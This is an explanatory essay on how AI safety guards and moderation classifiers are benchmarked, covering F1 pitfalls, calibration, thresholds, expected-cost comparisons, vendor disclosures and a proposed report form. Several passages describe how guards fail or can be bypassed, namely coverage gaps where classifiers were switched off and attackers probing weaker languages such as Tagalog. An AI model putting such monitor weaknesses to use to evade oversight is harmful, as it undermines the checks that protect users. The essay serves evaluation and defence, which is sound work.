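Someone choosing between two guards can usually find an F1 score for each, but the scores may be based on different policies, labels, prevalences, thresholds and prompts. Running both guards on the same items removes only some of these differences.

### Same prompts, different policies

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards on 7,232 prompts from WildGuard's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest. The company, which benchmarks AI models, tested dedicated guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general LLMs, and ranked them by average F1 across the three datasets. NVIDIA partnered on the project and made several of the tested guards, but Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It published every prompt template, so others can repeat most of the runs.

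The templates show that the guards were not all given the same policy. NVIDIA's template for one of its guards lists 23 forbidden categories, including profanity, copyright and unauthorized advice. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for GPT-OSS-Safeguard contains none of these three. It also gives a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of a safe request, while NVIDIA's list has a category called simply "Sexual". Both guards lose points wherever their verdicts differ from the datasets' labels, so the F1 can't show whether a guard misjudged a prompt or correctly applied a policy different from the one behind the labels.

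A single "unsafe" label can mix several policies. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) splits "unsafe" into offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for harm. On a set of online comments with a single merged label, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92% of the unsafe ones. When it had to judge intent alone, it caught 25%. The separate labels are approximate, because GPT-4.1 rated each text and fixed rules turned the ratings into labels. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a service concerned mainly with intent can't rely on a good score on merged labels.

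Averaging F1 also favours some operating points over others. Here are two invented guards, each with the same recall and false-positive rate on both datasets:

| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, ToxicChat (7% unsafe) | F1, XSTest (44% unsafe) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8% | 61% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 75% | 2% | 74% | 85% | 79% |

B has the higher average because false alarms lower F1 far more when unsafe prompts are rare. But even at ToxicChat's prevalence, an operator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should prefer A, whose errors are equivalent to 0.144 false alarms per prompt, compared with 0.194 for B. Artificial Analysis also charts recall and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) and advises buyers to decide which error hurts them more. Those charts are more useful than the ranking, but they show each guard at only one threshold.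 The company converted every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", even for guards that provide a score, so a buyer can't see how B would do with a lower threshold.

### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (July 2026) also reports calibration and releases the score for every item. It uses 198 to 200 items from each of seven English datasets, and about half of the items are harmful. The datasets are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiGen, Ethics (descriptions of moral and immoral actions) and ToxiChat (dialogues, easily confused with ToxicChat).

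The benchmark merges its datasets by mapping each one's labels to "flag" or "do not flag". Descriptions of immoral actions in Ethics become "flag", although few content policies forbid them. ToxiGen rates toxicity from 1 to 5, and the benchmark drops items rated 3, which are probably the hardest to judge. As a check, two LLMs relabelled 150 items from the other six datasets. Their chance-corrected agreement with the mapped labels was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis.

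The error rates below are averages over the datasets, as is the ECE for the four dedicated guards. The ECE for the general models is calculated on all items pooled together, which gives lower values (12.7% for OLMo-2-7B, instead of 17.2% when averaged over the datasets). The guards have no results for Ethics because it is outside their task.

| Model | Safe items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
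|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% |
| WildGuard (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Aegis (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |

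Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of the safe items, while OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of the harmful ones. Which model has the higher F1 depends on the definition, so a score labelled just "F1" could rank either one first. *Safety-Flag* uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "flag" and the F1 for "do not flag", and reports 64% for OLMo and 44% for Llama. The ordinary F1, which counts only "flag" as the positive class, is about 67% for Llama and less than 60% for OLMo.

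The averages also hide large differences between datasets. OLMo misses 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails but 16% in XSTest, and it flags 1% of the safe items in ToxiGen but 41% in Aegis.

The dedicated guards raise fewer false alarms than the average general model, but the comparison is not entirely fair. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are items it was never meant to flag. WildGuard and Aegis have an advantage because their training data overlaps with the datasets of the same names.

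### How much depends on the prompt

The general models answer a multiple-choice question in which (A) means "flag" and (B) means "do not flag". *Safety-Flag* tests whether the wording matters, using four models on three datasets, twelve combinations in all. In four of them, swapping the two letters switched the model's main error between flagging too much and flagging too little. On Ethics, OLMo originally flagged 3% of the safe items and missed 80% of the harmful ones. With the letters swapped, it flagged 73% of the safe items and missed 2% of the harmful ones. Rewording the instruction without changing the letters reversed the direction of error in only one combination.

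Counting reversals understates the effect of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much under every prompt, so none of its results count as reversals. But on average across the three datasets, it flagged 88% of the safe items with the original prompt, 62% with the reworded one and 37% with the letters swapped. The 85% in the table therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and another team could accurately report less than half of that. The test did not include the dedicated guards, which might be less sensitive to prompt changes because their formats are fixed.

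### What one temperature can repair

All six general models were overconfident. *Safety-Flag* fitted one temperature per model on half the items and measured calibration on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and ECE fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. Mistral's fell from 19.8% to 3.5%.

No verdict changed, so Llama still flagged 85% of the safe items after its ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%. The gains are a best case, because both halves come from the same seven datasets and have the same share of harmful items. Live traffic would also need a correction for prevalence.

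Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's errors will be concentrated among its least confident verdicts. If a person reviews the half of the items on which each model is least confident, Gemma's error rate drops from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half. OLMo's drops only from 32.2% to 24.7%, although its ECE was lower than Gemma's before scaling.

### Whether the guard is worth having

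*Safety-Flag* combines the two kinds of error into an expected cost per item:

R = (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate + prevalence × miss cost × miss rate

The miss cost is measured in false alarms. With a prevalence of 1% and a miss cost of 10, Gemma's cost is 0.99 × 0.272 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.075 = 0.277. OLMo's is 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.541 = 0.151. The table applies the formula to other models and to two rules that need no model at all:

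| | 1% unsafe | 10% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.511 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.151 | 0.629 | 2.754 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.193 | 0.254 | 0.528 |
| WildGuard | 0.141 | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.082 | 0.388 | 1.749 |
| Flag nothing | 0.100 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Flag everything | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

When 1% of items are harmful, OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the general models, but flagging nothing has a lower loss. Llama Guard 3 is the only model in the table that does better than flagging nothing at that rate, even though it misses a third of the harmful items. When 50% are harmful, Gemma does much better than OLMo but slightly worse than flagging everything.

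The published cost chart leaves out these two rules, flagging nothing and flagging everything. It shows which general model has the lowest cost for each of 15 combinations of prevalence and miss cost. OLMo wins five of them, but flagging nothing would have a lower cost in all five. Gemma wins one, where flagging everything would have a lower cost. Qwen2.5-32B wins the other nine, and these are the only combinations where the winning model does better than both rules. A published cost ranking should include both rules, because the guard ranked first can still be worse than no guard.

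OLMo and Gemma may still be useful as moderators. A very high threshold flags nothing and a very low one flags everything, so the best threshold for a given weighting of errors does at least as well as either rule on the same data. The results show that the default thresholds are badly placed for these conditions. Because the benchmark includes the scores, anyone can try other thresholds without running the models again. False-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, since many of the benchmark's safe items resemble harmful ones.

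### Comparing guards at the same false-positive rate

*Gate AI* partly separates the quality of a guard from the choice of its threshold. It evaluates a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. The detector's developers have a commercial interest in the result. They list Constellation Network e-mail addresses, refer to customers and compare their detector with Lakera Guard, which they call a commercial competitor.

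A single threshold for all datasets, set to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%, gives a recall of 95.4% and an F1 of 97.4%. A threshold of 0.5 raises F1 to 98.7% but also raises the false-positive rate to 4.2%. The extra false positives barely affect F1 because about 73% of the prompts are attacks. If only 1% of prompts were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 49% at the first threshold and 19% at 0.5.

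When a competitor has published a false-positive rate, Gate's developers adjust Gate's threshold to match it. On ILION-Bench, a set of role-play prompts, Gate's F1 was 74.6% at its usual threshold, compared with 85.2% for a competitor. At the competitor's false-positive rate of 7.9%, Gate's F1 rose to 83.6%, so most of the original gap came from the threshold rather than a difference in quality.

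However, the matched comparisons favour Gate in two ways. The developers choose the matching threshold on the same prompts they use for scoring, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the result. For competitors other than Lakera, their table also shows a matched result only if it improves on Gate's F1 or recall at the usual threshold, so buyers don't see the cases where matching hurt Gate.

The evaluation also condenses the thresholds θₛ that the separate datasets would need for the target false-positive rate into one measure of how well the global threshold θ suits them all:

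spread = standard deviation of (θₛ − θ)

Subtracting the same number from every value doesn't change a standard deviation, so θ has no effect on the result. If every dataset needed a threshold of 0.7 and the developers used 0.5, the standard deviation would be zero even though the threshold was wrong for every dataset. Taking the square root of the average squared difference from θ would capture this error. Listing the false-positive rate θ produces on each dataset would be better still, because a difference of 0.1 between thresholds may change few verdicts or many.

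The paper plots the thresholds for each dataset but doesn't state the spread or the 1% threshold as numbers in the text. It also says that the deployed detector was trained further on internal data, so customers don't get the exact version in the tables.

A report can give every threshold and error rate and still contain mistakes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* corrected one classifier's false-positive rate from 50% to 1.5%. The 50% figure would have ruled out a usable classifier. For another classifier in the same set, the published rate was 2.2% instead of 1.9%, an error no reader would have noticed. The rates could be recalculated only because the code and test data were public.

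### What developers and platforms disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the cyber safeguards for its flagship model Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It also warns that they can create friction for harmless users. The tenfold increase doesn't show how often the safeguards make errors. If all the blocked activity were harmful and the traffic had stayed the same, the earlier safeguards caught at most about 10% of the harmful activity. Alternatively, much of the extra blocking may affect borderline or harmless requests. An operator would need recall and the false-positive rate to tell which explanation is right.

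OpenAI runs the card's disallowed content evaluations with the system-level safeguards switched off, so the resulting tables measure the model that the guard protects and don't help with this. OpenAI also cautions in the card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change.

OpenAI estimated prevalence, which most guard evaluations leave out, by having the new model answer past ChatGPT conversations and grading the answers automatically. It expects about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns to violate its harassment policy. A guard that caught all of these with a false-positive rate of 1% would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would be less than 1%. The automatic grades are imprecise for such rare events, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, precision would stay below 10%.

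A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret unless the reader knows what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes only the flagged ones to a more accurate second classifier. The first can have a higher false-positive rate because its flags don't lead directly to refusals. If it flags 5% of 99,000 safe exchanges and the second clears 98% of the flagged ones, the system refuses 99 safe exchanges. It would refuse 4,950 if every flag from the first classifier led to a refusal.

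Error rates also cover only traffic that reaches the guard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal setting turned off logging and kept Anthropic's blocking classifiers from running on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Testing the classifiers themselves would not have revealed this gap. If 5% of unsafe prompts bypass a guard and it catches 90% of the rest, the service's recall is 85.5%.

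Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, except small ones, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. The article doesn't specify the denominator for this error rate. Suppose a tool removes 10,000 of a million posts, users appeal against 500 removals and the platform reverses 200. The platform could report an error rate of 40% (of appeals), 2% (of removals) or 0.02% (of posts). None of these figures is a false-positive rate or includes the harmful posts that the tool missed.

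### A one-page report form

A guard's developer or operator could put the missing information on one page. The form below does this for an invented guard. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column shows whether an outsider who sees only verdicts could fill in each field.

| Field | Entry | From verdicts alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard and policy | Example Guard 3.2 with prompt template 7; chat policy 4 | only if the vendor names them |
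| Score | Probability of "unsafe" from the two label tokens, without reasoning, then Platt scaling | no |
| Threshold and rule | 0.62, the lowest value that flagged at most 1% of the safe calibration prompts | no |
| Calibration data | 20,000 safe and 2,000 unsafe prompts from the service, July 2026 | no |
| Test data | 10,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe prompts from the service, August 2026; none used in training | yes, with the tester's own prompts |
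| Counts at the threshold in use | 680 caught, 320 missed, 94 false alarms, 9,906 passed correctly | yes |
| Target of 0.1% false positives | Threshold 0.93: recall 41% (38–44%), false positives 0.12% (0.06–0.21%) | no |
| Target of 1% | Threshold 0.62: recall 68% (65–71%), false positives 0.94% (0.76–1.15%) | yes, because it is in use |
| Target of 5% | Threshold 0.15: recall 86% (84–88%), false positives 5.1% (4.7–5.5%) | no |
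| Recall by category | Weapons 81% (72–87%), hate 69% (64–74%), fraud 67% (62–71%), self-harm 62% (55–68%) | yes |
| Recall by language | English 71% (68–74%), Spanish 65% (58–71%), Tagalog 53% (43–62%) | yes |
| False positives by language | English 0.7% (0.5–0.9%), Spanish 1.1% (0.7–1.7%), Tagalog 2.3% (1.5–3.4%) | yes |
| Public test | XSTest: recall 86% (81–90%), false positives 9% (6–13%) | yes |
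| Assumed prevalence | 1%, for a precision of 42%; 27% at half that prevalence and 60% at double | yes, if the tester can estimate it |
| Calibration | ECE 2.4% in 15 bins of equal size, measured with 9% unsafe prompts | no |
| Action on a flag | Refuses the prompt and tells the user | yes |
| Traffic covered | Typed prompts; not responses, uploaded files or staff accounts | only in part |
| Last validation | 1 September 2026; due again after any change to the guard, template or policy | yes, for the tester's own test |

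Readers can calculate other measures from the counts. F1 is 77% on the test data but only 52% on traffic with 1% unsafe prompts. Users who write in Tagalog get more false alarms and less protection than those who write in English, so changing the Tagalog threshold alone could not fix both problems.

Most of the fields that can't be filled in from verdicts alone are about the score. A vendor that returns only verdicts to customers can still complete the whole form if it has the scores internally. If the guard produces only a label, the vendor should say so and report the guard's single operating point.

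Results on the form aren't comparable between two guards if each vendor tests on its own traffic. A rival with a recall of 75% at a 1% target may have been tested on easier prompts. The form therefore also includes a public test, which allows a rough comparison between vendors. The results on the service's own traffic show what its users will experience. A buyer choosing between two guards should run both on the same sample of their own traffic.

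XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, too few to show that a guard meets a strict limit on false positives. *Safety-Flag*'s fixed item list is broader, but its roughly 700 safe items are still too few for a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. A guard that flagged none of them could still have a rate of 0.4%.

### Gaming, attackers and cost

Once buyers compare guards by recall at a 1% false-positive rate, vendors will tune for that number. They could fill their own test with easy safe prompts, because a threshold that flags 1% of recipe requests may flag 20% of medical questions. Requiring results on a named public set with difficult safe prompts makes this harder. Vendors could also train on the public set. A private set protects against that if it is refreshed regularly and held by someone who doesn't sell guards. Both tricks can also inflate F1, so they are not a reason to keep using it instead.

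Attackers could also read the form and learn from the language row that Tagalog is worth trying. They could find that out without the form, since by the usual sample-size formula, about 110 unsafe prompts in each language are enough to detect a difference between 71% and 53%. Hiding the row would delay them by an afternoon, unless the service bans accounts that send so many unsafe prompts. For categories such as biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic, a vendor has better grounds for showing the breakdown only to vetted auditors and large customers. The vendor should then state on the public form that it withheld the breakdown.

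Labelling is the main expense. FlexBench's annotators labelled 25 to 90 items an hour, and at that rate the 11,000 test prompts on the form would take between 120 and 440 hours. Finding the 1,000 unsafe prompts takes longer, because if 1% of traffic is unsafe, a random sample would need about 100,000 prompts to include that many.

A vendor can spread that cost across many customers. A small operator can use 1,000 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, which take 13 to 48 hours to label, and leave the 0.1% row blank. Its intervals will be wide and its breakdowns by language will be rough, but it will learn whether its guard flags about 1% of harmless prompts or 10%. It couldn't learn that from an average F1 on somebody else's data.
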